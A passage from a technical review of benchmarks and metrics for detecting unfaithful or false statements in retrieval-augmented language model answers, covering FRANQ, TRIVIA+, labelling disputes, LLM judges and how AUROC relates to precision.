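The totals imply that at least 955 of Llama 3B's propositions are unfaithful but true. They give looser bounds on the other combinations. Between 28.4% and 37.3% of its propositions are both faithful and true, and the false ones could be either faithful or unfaithful.

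The "true" labels received much less checking than the others because volunteers rechecked only the propositions that GPT-4o had called false or unverifiable. In a random sample of 100 propositions from Llama 3B, people judged ten to be false, and six of those were still labelled "true" in the finished data as a result. A sample of 76 from Falcon 3B contained five false propositions, none of which were labelled "true". Two people who labelled the same 100 propositions agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.552 for truth and 0.586 for faithfulness.

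### How FRANQ estimates truth

FRANQ first estimates how likely it is that the retrieved passages support a proposition c, then treats the two possibilities separately:

P(c is true) = P(faithful) × P(true | faithful) + (1 − P(faithful)) × P(true | unfaithful).

AlignScore supplies P(faithful). For P(true | unfaithful), Fadeeva and colleagues remove the passages from the prompt and multiply the probabilities the model gives to the words of the claim. They reason that if the passages don't support a claim, it probably came from the model's memory, so the model's confidence without the passages is relevant. For P(true | faithful), they use another signal, such as an entailment model or the probability of the claim with the passages present. In long answers, the choice of signal hardly affected the results.

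A product of word probabilities gets smaller as a claim gets longer, so it needs converting before it can serve as the probability that the claim is true. FRANQ converts it with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing function to labelled examples. The condition-calibrated version fits separate functions for faithful and unfaithful claims, each using only examples of that kind. If 85% of the unfaithful training claims with raw scores near 0.2 are true, for example, a raw score of 0.2 for an unfaithful claim becomes 0.85.

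Take "Its tower is white" from the lighthouse example, with invented scores. AlignScore gives it a 0.10 chance of being faithful. The calibrated chance of truth is 0.95 if it is faithful and 0.85 if it is not, so

P(true) = 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.095 + 0.765 = 0.86.

Using the raw score of 0.2 instead of 0.85 would give only 0.275. Suppose that "Its tower is red" has the same AlignScore but a calibrated chance of 0.65 of being true if unfaithful. Its estimate is then 0.68, so FRANQ would rank the false colour as more suspect than the true one, while AlignScore alone would give them the same score.

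The method has more trouble with errors in the source. The lighthouse opened in 1871, but "It opened in 1874" repeats a misprint in the passage. AlignScore might therefore give the sentence 0.98, and the method's estimate would then be about 0.94. Fadeeva and colleagues tested this problem on short answers by having GPT-4o insert false details into half of the retrieved passages. In that test, the model's own knowledge was the best signal for faithful claims too.

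FRANQ helped on the long answers, but not reliably. The table gives the AUC-PR for finding false propositions, where chance is about 0.05 to 0.06.

| Model | AlignScore alone | Best method other than FRANQ | FRANQ, condition-calibrated | FRANQ, calibrated on all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.075 | 0.124 | 0.140 | 0.103 |
| Falcon 3B | 0.104 | 0.162 | 0.173 | 0.074 |
| Llama 8B | 0.068 | 0.102 | 0.081 | 0.043 |
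| Gemma 4B | 0.061 | 0.112 | 0.090 | 0.150 |

The version calibrated on all examples did best for Gemma 4B and worse than chance for Llama 8B. Each of those test sets has only 500 propositions, fewer than 30 of them false, so the order of the methods could easily change with new data. Even with a score of 0.173, most of the propositions a user flagged would be true. On short answers, the condition-calibrated version had the highest average AUC-PR for all four models tested, but it beat the next-best method by between 0.002 and 0.022.

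### Should a true addition count as an error?

Fadeeva and colleagues argue that a correct statement from the model's memory should not count as a hallucination. Niu and colleagues counted such statements as hallucinations in RAGTruth. Part of this disagreement comes from what each group asked its models to do. In their prompt for questions, Niu and colleagues told the models to answer strictly from the passages, so a true addition broke the instructions. Fadeeva and colleagues asked for such additions in their prompt.

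With strict labels, no one has to search the web, and a label stays valid when websites change. A reader can also expect to find the statement in the cited document, which matters when a system is meant to answer only from a company's own files or a patient's record. FaithBench provides some evidence that fewer grades are easier to apply, since agreement fell when annotators had to separate the questionable cases.

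But even under a strict rule, annotators have to decide, for example, whether "green jacket" is vocabulary or a fact about golf. One of Fadeeva and colleagues' passages says that most chestnuts ripen within a period of 10 to 30 days, and the answer calls that period the best time to harvest them. AlignScore gives the claim 0.61, which fairly reflects how uncertain a careful reader might be. With a yes-or-no label, this small inference would count the same as an invented date.

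Language models don't apply a strict rule consistently either. Valjakka and colleagues gave two leading models the same faithfulness prompt and compared their verdicts with human judgements of truth. For answers by Llama 3 8B, GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.306 and wrongly flagged 110 of the 300 answers, while Claude Opus 4.7 had a kappa of 0.712 and wrongly flagged 27. With a prompt about factual correctness instead, GPT-5.4's kappa rose to 0.779 and Claude's to 0.764, so Claude had apparently applied the faithfulness prompt more leniently. In a separate test, removing the extra details from answers cut the false-alarm rate from 52.9% to 23.2%, which suggests that those details caused many of the false alarms.

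For a system that must use only its source, the strict rule is the right one for the final score, because the system was told not to add anything, even if it is true. The annotators still needn't record only two labels. Anyone can merge Out-Dependent with Fabricated afterwards, but separating them later means reading every source again. The finer label requires a web search, though in VeriGray only for the sentences that the document didn't support.

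For a general assistant that is allowed to use information from its training, truth is a better target than faithfulness. In Fadeeva and colleagues' data, at least 85% of Llama 3B's unfaithful propositions were true, so a warning on every one of them would mostly mislead the user about the answer's accuracy.

### What relabelling does to a detector's score

AUROC compares pairs of sentences, which makes the effect of moving a group easy to calculate. Let U be the clearly unfaithful sentences, S the supported ones and O the Out-Dependent ones, with n for the number in each group. A(X, Y) is the AUROC when the detector should flag group X and pass group Y. If a benchmark leaves out the Out-Dependent sentences, the AUROC is simply A(U, S). Otherwise it is a weighted average:

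O counted as unfaithful: [n_U × A(U, S) + n_O × A(O, S)] / (n_U + n_O)

O counted as faithful: [n_S × A(U, S) + n_O × A(U, O)] / (n_S + n_O)

VeriGray contains unfaithful, supported and Out-Dependent sentences in a ratio of 14 to 76 to 8. Suppose two detectors each separate the unfaithful sentences from the supported ones with an AUROC of 0.85. They can still differ on the Out-Dependent sentences. A source checker that uses only the document gives them the same scores as unfaithful sentences, while a knowledgeable judge that can tell they are true gives them the same scores as supported ones.

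| Out-Dependent sentences | Source checker | Knowledgeable judge |
|---|---|---|
| left out | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| counted as unfaithful | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| counted as faithful | 0.82 | 0.85 |

The detectors tie if the benchmark drops the disputed sentences, but either can win if it keeps them. The judge loses more than the checker because the eight sentences make up over a third of the unfaithful class when added to it, but less than a tenth of the faithful class when added there. Unfaithful sentences are usually the minority, so counting a few disputed sentences as errors can have a large effect.

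Fadeeva and colleagues' results for Llama 3B show the same effect with real detectors. The scores in each row stay the same, and only the labels change.

| Signal | AUROC for faithfulness | AUROC for truth | AUROC for truth, unfaithful propositions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.856 | 0.616 | 0.477 |
| Word probabilities with the passages | 0.614 | 0.497 | 0.538 |
| Word probabilities without the passages | 0.273 | 0.523 | 0.667 |

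AlignScore is good at finding unfaithful propositions but no better than chance at telling which of them are false. The model's confidence without the passages is good at telling which are false but poor at finding unfaithful propositions. Its score of 0.273 for faithfulness means the model tended to be more confident about unfaithful propositions than faithful ones, as one would expect if the unfaithful ones came from its memory.

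Rankings of text generators can also change. Among the ten models in FaithBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fourth-lowest error rate (49.2%) when Bao and colleagues counted only unwanted hallucinations. When they also counted questionable and benign ones, its rate rose to 83.6% and it fell to a tie for seventh.

Removing disputed items can favour some detectors over others. Seo and colleagues sampled 1,749 statements from 14 fact-checking datasets and judged 159 ambiguous (9.1%) and 117 mislabelled (6.7%). After they dropped the ambiguous statements and corrected the wrong labels, MiniCheck's macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, rose from 73.4 to 81.2. But OpenAI's o1 rose more, from 72.7 to 85.4, and MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth among nine detectors.

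The way they found the bad labels may have contributed to that fall. They examined a statement only if at least one of four large language models disagreed with its label and other models approved the reasoning. Every correction therefore brought a label closer to a language model's output, and they never reviewed labels that only MiniCheck would have contradicted. People confirmed each correction, so the new labels are probably better than the old ones, but some of o1's gain may still come from its similarity to the models used to select labels for review.

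## TRIVIA+: long sources and disputed labels

RAGTruth's sources are short enough for an annotator to read in full. Longer sources make errors harder to find for both people and detectors. Chen and colleagues, at Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University, published TRIVIA+ in July 2026 to test detectors on longer sources. It has 3,224 answers, and its sources average 9,300 characters, about seven times the average for RAGTruth's question-answering task. The longest source has 94,000 characters, but half have about 2,800 or fewer, and only 30% have more than 5,000.

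The benchmark behind *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses documents of up to 32,000 tokens, which is probably longer still. But its organisers have not released the models' answers, so outsiders can't test detectors on them.

### Choosing answers by word overlap

Chen and colleagues took questions, source texts and reference answers from five existing datasets. They had Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and a commercial model from 2024 answer the questions using those texts. They could not name the commercial model for legal reasons.

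| Where the questions come from | Answers | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| DROP (reasoning over a paragraph) | 1,339 | 50.0% |
| MS MARCO (web searches) | 763 | 18.1% |
| Natural Questions | 674 | 29.4% |
| TriviaQA | 309 | 31.7% |
| CovidQA (medical documents) | 139 | 14.4% |

DROP alone supplies about 60% of the unfaithful answers.

Annotators' time was limited, so Chen and colleagues looked for answers that were likely to contain errors. They compared the commercial model's answer to each question with the reference answer using ROUGE, a measure of shared words, and kept the question only if the score was below 0.1. The other two models then answered the same questions.

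This filter doesn't change any wording, so the errors are ones the models made on their own. Errors that a model is asked to make can be far too easy to spot. A fine-tuned Mistral 7B reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, a dataset for which GPT-3.5 was prompted to produce wrong answers, but 0.663 on TRIVIA+.

But the filter affects which answers are in the dataset, so the 35% share of unfaithful answers doesn't show how often these models err in normal use. Requiring low overlap also favours long answers to questions with short reference answers. For example, if the reference is a single word and a correct 20-word answer uses it once, precision is 1/20 and recall is 1, so the F1 version of ROUGE gives 0.095, just under the cut-off.

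Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may leave out subtle errors, such as one wrong detail in an answer that otherwise matches the reference. To check for bias, they split the answers into two groups by overlap and compared the AUROC of three detectors. The scores were 0.775, 0.791 and 0.722 for overlap below 0.01, and 0.723, 0.772 and 0.722 for overlap between 0.01 and 0.1. Chen and colleagues conclude that the filter does not favour errors that are easy to detect. But both groups lie below the cut-off, so the check covers none of the answers that the filter removed. Two of the three detectors also scored lower in the higher-overlap group, which is a reason to suspect that errors in the removed answers would be harder to detect.

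### From four sentence labels to one answer label

Annotators gave each sentence one of four labels. The scheme closely follows the one in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), where a language model labels each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or needing no support.

| Label | Meaning | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | the article backs the sentence, directly or by inference | faithful |
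| Contradicted | the sentence conflicts with the article | unfaithful |
| Not Mentioned | the article neither confirms nor refutes the sentence | unfaithful |
| Supplementary | a side remark, such as a note that the answer reflects the model's reading of the article | faithful |

The guidelines settle some of the cases that VeriGray puts in a separate category. Annotators could look up general terms and concepts, but not specific events, dates or people. In one example, an article quotes someone called Docter on a fifth *Toy Story* film, and the answer describes him as Pixar's chief creative officer. The correct label is Not Mentioned because the article doesn't give his job. When two labels seemed to fit equally well, annotators had to choose the stricter one.

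Chen and colleagues illustrate the labels with a question about the date of the Battle of Gettysburg. The source gives the battle's dates and location. It also states that the battle had the most casualties of the war, without giving a number, and that people often call it the war's turning point.

| Sentence in the answer | Label |
|---|---|
| The battle lasted from 1 to 3 July 1863. | Supported |
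| It took place near Gettysburg and caused over 50,000 casualties. | Not Mentioned |
| Many regard it as the turning point of the war. | Supported |

An answer gets the strictest label given to any of its sentences. Contradicted is the strictest, followed by Not Mentioned and then Supported. One unsupported number therefore makes the whole Gettysburg answer unfaithful, even though the number is close to the usual historical estimate.

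Chen and colleagues published detector scores only for whole answers. A detector that wrongly flagged the dates in the first sentence and missed the casualty figure would still get full credit for the Gettysburg answer. They promised to release the sentence labels as well, which would allow a stricter test.

### How well the annotators agreed

The annotators were 18 fluent English speakers. After two rounds of training, their individual accuracy was about 77%, rising to 89% when two of them agreed. If two people are each right 77% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their mistakes are unrelated, their shared verdict should be right 92% of the time:

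0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²) = 0.92.

With four labels to choose from, it should be right even more often, because two annotators who are both wrong may pick different labels. The lower figure of 89% suggests that annotators tended to mislabel the same sentences.

For the first third of the data, Chen and colleagues added annotators only where they were needed:

1. Two annotators label the item.
2. If they disagree, two more label it.
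3. If fewer than three of the four agree, another two label it, making six.

For the rest, they first removed several weak annotators using the Dawid–Skene model, a statistical method from 1979 that estimates people's error rates without an answer key. The method starts from provisional labels, such as the majority votes, and estimates how often each annotator confuses one label with another. It then uses those rates to recalculate the most likely labels, and repeats both steps until the results settle. The probability that an item's true label is j is

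P(j | votes) ∝ P(j) × ∏ₖ P(vote of annotator k | j).

Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, and both labels are equally common. If the first calls a sentence unfaithful and the other two call it faithful, the odds that it is unfaithful are 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 to 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 4 to 1, despite the majority vote. Chen and colleagues used the model only to choose annotators. Three of the chosen annotators labelled each item, and the majority vote set its label.

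On items with three independent votes, Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among more than two annotators, was 0.46. Agreement was therefore slightly less than halfway from chance to perfect. By comparison, Valjakka and colleagues measured a Cohen's kappa of 0.808 between two annotators who judged the truth of 300 short answers.

Voting corrects some of these mistakes. If three annotators are each right 77% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 87% of the time. Under the strictest-label rule, a single sentence still wrongly labelled Not Mentioned after voting gets a faithful answer labelled unfaithful, but wrongly passing a bad sentence changes the answer's label only if the answer has no other error.

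### Detector results

Chen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. They also tried adding to its prompt three examples it had misjudged, and using an automatic tool to rewrite that longer prompt. The last row of this table shows a program that calls every answer unfaithful. Its scores are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy of the other detectors.

| Detector | Precision, TRIVIA+ | Recall, TRIVIA+ | F1, TRIVIA+ | F1, RAGTruth questions |
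|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.601 | 0.821 | 0.694 | 0.617 |
| Judge with three examples | 0.585 | 0.848 | 0.692 | 0.628 |
| Judge with rewritten prompt | 0.564 | 0.826 | 0.670 | 0.538 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.629 | 0.728 | 0.675 | 0.346 |
| SelfCheckGPT with a small GPT-4 model | 0.486 | 0.835 | 0.614 | 0.342 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.581 | 0.772 | 0.663 | 0.671 |
| Flag every answer | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

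The TRIVIA+ test set has 645 answers, of which about 224 are unfaithful. The plain judge caught about 184 of these and wrongly flagged about 122 faithful answers. Its F1 has a standard error of roughly 0.023, so its lead of 0.031 over the fine-tuned model could easily be chance. But the comparison slightly favours the fine-tuned model, because Chen and colleagues chose its threshold to maximise F1 on the test set itself. A prompted judge with no training data is therefore at least a close match for a trained detector here. (They lead with F1 because the judge gives only a yes or no, and report AUROC and AUC-PR in an appendix.)

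On the RAGTruth questions, the fine-tuned model still leads, by 0.671 to 0.617. Chen and colleagues contrast their results with those of Niu and colleagues, whose fine-tuned detector beat GPT-4-turbo by a wide margin over all three tasks. The gap now looks smaller. Part of the remaining gap may come from errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed, which count against a prompted judge more than against a model trained on their labels. The fine-tuned model also had more than twice as many training answers on RAGTruth as on TRIVIA+.

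TRIVIA+ mostly tests for conflicts with the source. Chen and colleagues report each detector's recall separately for Contradicted and Not Mentioned answers, and all the percentages are consistent with 197 Contradicted answers and 27 Not Mentioned ones. In RAGTruth, baseless content is more common than conflicts. One reason for the difference is the strictest-label rule in TRIVIA+, which counts an answer with both kinds of error as Contradicted. Another is probably that TRIVIA+ includes questions from DROP, where a wrong count or date usually conflicts with the paragraph. The judge caught 83.2% of the Contradicted answers and 74.1% of the Not Mentioned ones, but with only 27 answers in the second group, the gap could be due to chance.

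### What longer sources do to the scores

Every detector has a lower F1 on sources longer than 5,000 characters. The bottom two rows show the share of unfaithful answers in the full dataset and the F1 of a program that flags everything.

| Detector | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| Judge with three examples | 0.711 | 0.732 | 0.594 |
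| Judge with rewritten prompt | 0.701 | 0.725 | 0.535 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |
| SelfCheckGPT with a small GPT-4 model | 0.700 | 0.632 | 0.506 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |
| Share of answers that are unfaithful | 40.0% | 36.6% | 27.8% |
| Flag every answer | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.44 |

There is no clear evidence here that long sources made the judge worse, although Chen and colleagues read this as a sharp decline. F1 falls when unfaithful answers become rarer, even if the detector is just as good at telling faithful answers from unfaithful ones. Overall, the plain judge flags 82% of unfaithful answers and 29% of faithful ones. If both rates stayed the same at every length, its F1 would fall from about 0.73 on the shortest sources to 0.64 on the longest. Its actual F1 falls by the same amount, from 0.71 to 0.62.

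Long sources probably hurt some of the other detectors. The same calculation for the fine-tuned model predicts a fall from 0.70 to 0.61, but its score on long sources was only 0.504. Chen and colleagues had dropped the longest 16% of its training examples, so it was trained on few such texts. For SelfCheckGPT with Claude, the calculation predicts a fall from 0.70 to 0.63, but the actual fall was from 0.74 to 0.51.

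The type of question may also change with source length. DROP's sources are paragraphs, so the longest sources presumably come from the other datasets, which contain different kinds of questions. Keeping the questions fixed and adding irrelevant text to their sources would separate the effect of length from that of question type.

Length is also a practical barrier for ReDeEP, which stores attention matrices that grow with the square of the text's length. On a 95 GB graphics card, it ran out of memory on 14% of the test answers when Llama 2 7B supplied the signals and on 22% with Llama 2 13B. Chen and colleagues gave those answers a neutral score. ReDeEP's F1 was 0.535 with the 7B model and 0.531 with the 13B model, barely above the 0.52 for flagging everything.

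### Testing a judge on a judge's labels

Human labels are expensive, so many researchers use a model's verdicts instead, as Wu and colleagues did with AutoAIS for the SynCheck biographies. To see how such labels affect the scores, Chen and colleagues replaced the human test labels with four noisier sets. One set contains an LLM judge's verdicts, which match the human labels for 74.9% of answers. Each of the other three changes 15% of the human labels. The first adopts all the minority votes of particular annotators, the second adopts minority votes picked at random, and the third flips labels at random.

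| Test labels | Judge with three examples | Judge with rewritten prompt | SelfCheckGPT with Claude | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 0.692 | 0.670 | 0.675 | 0.663 |
| LLM judge | 0.929 | 0.912 | 0.763 | 0.708 |
| Particular annotators' minority votes | 0.682 | 0.664 | 0.678 | 0.664 |
| Random minority votes | 0.636 | 0.622 | 0.644 | 0.612 |
| Random flips | 0.613 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.620 |

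The judge with three examples in its prompt scored 0.929 because the machine labels it was tested against are almost certainly the plain judge's verdicts, and adding the examples rarely changed those verdicts. The labels and the plain judge have the same accuracy, 74.9%, and Chen and colleagues do not report the plain judge's score on these labels. The 0.929 therefore shows how consistent the judge is, but little about how well it finds unfaithful answers.

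F1 slightly exaggerates the effect, because the judge called 47% of answers unfaithful and the annotators only 35%. Accuracy shows the effect more clearly. When machine labels replaced human ones, the accuracy of the judge with three examples rose from 0.738 to 0.930, while that of the fine-tuned model fell from 0.727 to 0.685. A researcher with only the machine labels would have concluded that the judge was far ahead, although the two differ by 0.011 on human labels.

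Training on machine labels did much less harm. The fine-tuned model's F1 on human test labels was 0.643 when trained on the judge's labels and 0.663 when trained on human labels, a difference well within the margin of error.

### When machine labels agree with people

Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, reached a more favourable conclusion about machine labels. Their detector adjusts a model's uncertainty according to how actively the model is copying from its source. They tested it partly on answers to CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages, and used GPT-4o to label those answers. To check the labels, three team members judged 100 of the answers. Pairs of team members agreed on 80.7% of them on average, and GPT-4o's labels matched the human labels on 80.8%, averaged over five versions of its prompt.

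But the two percentages come from different sets of answers. Kuleshova and colleagues compared GPT-4o with people only on answers where all three annotators had agreed. If u is the share of such answers, then u + (1 − u)/3 = 0.807, because only one of the three pairs of annotators agrees when the vote is split, so u = 0.71. They therefore tested GPT-4o on roughly the easiest 71% of the answers, where agreement between people is 100% by definition.

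Even at face value, their result is compatible with that of Chen and colleagues. CoQA answers have a median length of two to five words, so there is usually only one thing to check, whereas a judge on TRIVIA+ may have to compare several sentences with thousands of characters. The measures also differ, since 0.808 is an accuracy and 0.692 is an F1. In both studies, a language model was roughly as reliable as one person. The plain judge's accuracy on TRIVIA+ was 0.749, close to the 0.77 of a single trained annotator, although the annotators were judging sentences.

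As with the AutoAIS labels, whether that is good enough depends on how far the detectors share the labelling model's mistakes. Most of the detectors that Kuleshova and colleagues compared use the generator's probabilities and attention, so they have less in common with GPT-4o than another LLM judge would. When Gemini 3.1 Pro relabelled 703 of the answers, it agreed with GPT-4o on 91%, and the six detectors' AUROCs changed by at most 0.04. This check would not reveal mistakes that both labelling models make. Kuleshova and colleagues also used GPT-4o to label news summaries with a median length of 32 to 55 words, but their human check covered only CoQA.

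Ridder and Schilling (2024), in *The HalluRAG Dataset*, used a model to label individual sentences. They took facts from Wikipedia that were too recent for the tested models to have learned, and GPT-4o wrote a question about each one. The tested models answered every question twice, once with the relevant passage in the prompt and once with unrelated text. GPT-4o then judged whether each of 19,731 sentences conflicted with the passage, was supported by it, contained factual information, and indicated that there was no clear answer. A fixed table converted each combination of these four judgments into a label.

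GPT-4o matched the human labels on 268 of 274 HalluRAG sentences (97.8%). This is far better than the judge's result on TRIVIA+, but the task was much easier. GPT-4o had the right passage and the exact answer, and each chunk in the models' prompts had at most 750 characters. The high accuracy is good evidence for HalluRAG's labels, but it does little to show that machine labels are reliable on long sources.

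Later researchers can also use such labels in ways that the original check did not cover. Furumai and colleagues tested their token-level detector on HalluRAG by giving every token the label of its whole sentence. If GPT-4o rejected a sentence because of one wrong date, the detector loses points for not flagging the correct words around it.

### When people side with the models

Human labels can be wrong too. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of summaries from the TRUE collection. Two people then reviewed cases where the models and the benchmark label did not all agree. Where both models contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from QAGS-CNNDM and 55 of 63 from SummEval. Where GPT-5 Mini alone contradicted the label, they sided with it in only 4 of 22 cases.

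The procedure favoured the models. Both reviewers co-wrote the study, and they saw each model's explanation and the words it flagged before deciding. The original annotators had no chance to explain their labels. If the reviewers still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote settled the case, with each of the two models counting as one of the five votes. SummEval's strict conversion rule may also explain some of the disputes.

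Even so, a label that two different models reject is worth rechecking, as the re-annotations of RAGTruth also suggest. A fairer review would hide the models' explanations from the reviewers and not count the models' votes. On TRIVIA+, it would best start with the roughly 122 answers that the judge flagged and the annotators passed. If the annotators missed errors in even 30 of them, the judge's precision would rise from 0.60 to 0.70.

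## From an AUROC score to flagged sentences

SynCheck's AUROC on Llama 2 7B's question-answering sentences is 0.833, so it ranks a random unfaithful sentence as more suspect than a random faithful one five times out of six. Someone looking at a flagged sentence instead needs the precision, which is the chance that the flag is right. Precision depends on the threshold and the base rate of unfaithful sentences as well as on the ranking.

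### How many flags are right

The test set has 1,453 sentences, of which Wu and colleagues count 90.7% as faithful. That leaves about 135 unfaithful sentences and 1,318 faithful ones. The published results give the area under the ROC curve but not the curve itself, so the calculation has to assume a shape. The binormal model assumes that the scores of faithful and unfaithful sentences each follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. If both have the same spread and their averages are d standard deviations apart, then

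AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

TPR = Φ(d − z),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, and z is how far the threshold lies above the average faithful score, in standard deviations.

If the scores of faithful and unfaithful sentences are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.833 means that the two averages are d = 1.366 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags 20% of faithful sentences is z = 0.842 standard deviations above the faithful average, so it flags Φ(1.366 − 0.842) = Φ(0.524), or 70%, of unfaithful sentences.

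Unfaithful sentences flagged: 0.70 × 135 ≈ 94

Faithful sentences flagged: 0.20 × 1,318 ≈ 264

Precision: 94 / (94 + 264) ≈ 26%

Almost three in four flags would be wrong, and the detector would still miss 41 unfaithful sentences. If false alarms were independent, a ten-sentence answer with no errors would have an 89% chance of getting at least one flag.

Precision is low mainly because unfaithful sentences are rare. In Llama's F-100-anti biographies, where 46% of sentences are unfaithful, the same two error rates would give a precision of 75%. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives a smaller example. A classifier that catches 60% of positives and wrongly flags 40% of negatives has a precision of 0.6 on 10 positives and 10 negatives, but 0.33 on 5 positives and 15 negatives.

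The equal-spread assumption matters little at a 20% false positive rate but a lot at low rates. Every column in this table has an AUROC of 0.833. The cells show how many of the 135 unfaithful sentences the detector catches, with the precision in brackets.

| False positive rate | Faithful sentences flagged | Equal spread | Unfaithful scores spread twice as widely | Unfaithful scores spread half as widely |
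|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13 | 23 (63%) | 63 (83%) | 1 (6%) |
| 5% | 66 | 53 (44%) | 81 (55%) | 17 (21%) |
| 20% | 264 | 94 (26%) | 101 (28%) | 92 (26%) |
| 50% | 659 | 123 (16%) | 116 (15%) | 133 (17%) |

A user who can tolerate only a few false alarms therefore learns very little from the AUROC. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) makes a broader objection from medicine. A doctor choosing a treatment knows the test result and needs the probability of illness given that result. The ROC curve's rates are instead probabilities of a test result given whether the patient is ill, which the doctor doesn't know.

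MiniCheck's AUROC on the same sentences was 0.788. Under the equal-spread assumption, it would catch 83 unfaithful sentences with the same 264 false alarms, 11 or 12 fewer than SynCheck would catch. A detector would need an AUROC of about 0.92 to catch 70% of the unfaithful sentences and have half its flags be correct.

False alarms can make a system withhold supported content, as an experiment by Wu and colleagues shows. Their system refused to answer whenever SynCheck scored any sentence below 0.7. For Llama on the question-answering task, this cut the average output from 10.9 propositions to 3.5, counting refusals as zero. The share of propositions that the source supported, as judged by an automatic checker, rose only from 62.8% to 63.9%. For Mistral, output fell from 7.4 propositions to 0.9, and the supported share dropped slightly. Refusing a whole answer because of one sentence is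 a harsh rule, but the test suggests that a respectable AUROC is not enough to make it work.

### Yes-or-no judges

A judge that returns only a verdict has a single point on the ROC plot. As *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) describes, the standard method joins observed points with straight lines. The curve therefore runs from (0, 0) to the judge's point and on to (1, 1), and the area beneath it is

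½ × FPR × TPR + ½ × (1 − FPR) × (TPR + 1) = ½ × (TPR + 1 − FPR).

Since 1 − FPR is the share of faithful items passed, this is exactly the balanced accuracy.

The results of Chen and colleagues confirm it. On RAGTruth's questions, they give their LLM judge a precision of 0.482, a recall of 0.856 and an accuracy of 0.806. Let π be the share of answers that are unfaithful. The judge misses 0.144π of all answers, and its false alarms amount to 0.856π × 0.518/0.482, or 0.920π. Together these are the 19.4% of verdicts that are wrong:

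0.144π + 0.920π = 0.194, so π = 0.182.

The false positive rate is 0.920 × 0.182 / 0.818 = 0.205, and the AUROC is ½ × (0.856 + 0.795) = 0.825, which matches the published figure. Half the answers in HaluEval are unfaithful, so plain accuracy and balanced accuracy are the same on that benchmark. For each of the three versions of the judge, the published HaluEval accuracy is identical to the published AUROC.

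Comparing a judge's AUROC with that of a graded detector is therefore misleading. The fine-tuned Mistral 7B has an AUROC of 0.871 on the same questions, 0.046 above the judge. But at the threshold used for its published F1, it catches 70.0% of unfaithful answers and wrongly flags 8.7% of faithful ones, a balanced accuracy of only 0.807. A different threshold might raise that figure, since Chen and colleagues chose this one to maximise F1. The judge might also do better if it gave graded scores. Under the equal-spread assumption, a detector whose ROC curve passes through the judge's point would have an AUROC of about 0.91.

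The SynCheck comparison may have the same problem. If Wu and colleagues scored GPT-4-Turbo's lists of spans as yes or no, GPT-4-Turbo's AUROCs are balanced accuracies and should be compared with SynCheck's balanced accuracy at its best threshold. With equal spreads, that accuracy is Φ(d/2).

| Llama 2 7B task | GPT-4-Turbo, AUROC and balanced accuracy | SynCheck, AUROC | SynCheck, estimated best balanced accuracy |
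|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.705 | 0.833 | 0.753 |
| Summarisation | 0.773 | 0.787 | 0.713 |
| Data-to-text | 0.794 | 0.785 | 0.712 |

On these estimates, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts would have been more accurate than SynCheck's on both summaries and business descriptions, although GPT-4-Turbo's AUROC is higher only on the descriptions. Muschelli similarly calls AUROC "a potentially misleading metric" for yes-or-no predictors in the title of a paper cited in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024).

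### Straight lines on a precision-recall plot

Joining points with straight lines is correct on an ROC plot but not on a precision-recall plot. Chen and colleagues report an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.682 for the same judge on RAGTruth's questions. That number comes from two straight lines. The first runs from a recall of 0 and a precision of 1 to the judge's point at (0.856, 0.482), and the second runs from there to (1, 0.182), where the detector flags everything and precision equals the base rate:

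0.856 × (1 + 0.482)/2 + 0.144 × (0.482 + 0.182)/2 = 0.634 + 0.048 = 0.682.

The first line shows higher precision than the judge can achieve. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge would flag about 324, of which 156 are unfaithful. It gives all 324 the same score, so a user who wanted to flag only half of them would have to pick at random. That half would contain about 78 unfaithful answers and 84 faithful ones, so precision would still be 0.48, while the first line puts it at 0.74.

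Saito and Rehmsmeier give the correct curve between two points A and B. If x is the number of extra true positives gained on the way from A to B, then

precision = (TP_A + x) / (TP_A + x + FP_A + x × (FP_B − FP_A)/(TP_B − TP_A)).

This formula gives an area of about 0.45. Average precision, which uses steps instead of a curve, gives 0.856 × 0.482 + 0.144 × 0.182 = 0.44. The straight-line method inflates scores so much that a program flagging every answer would score 0.59 on this test set, where chance is 0.18.

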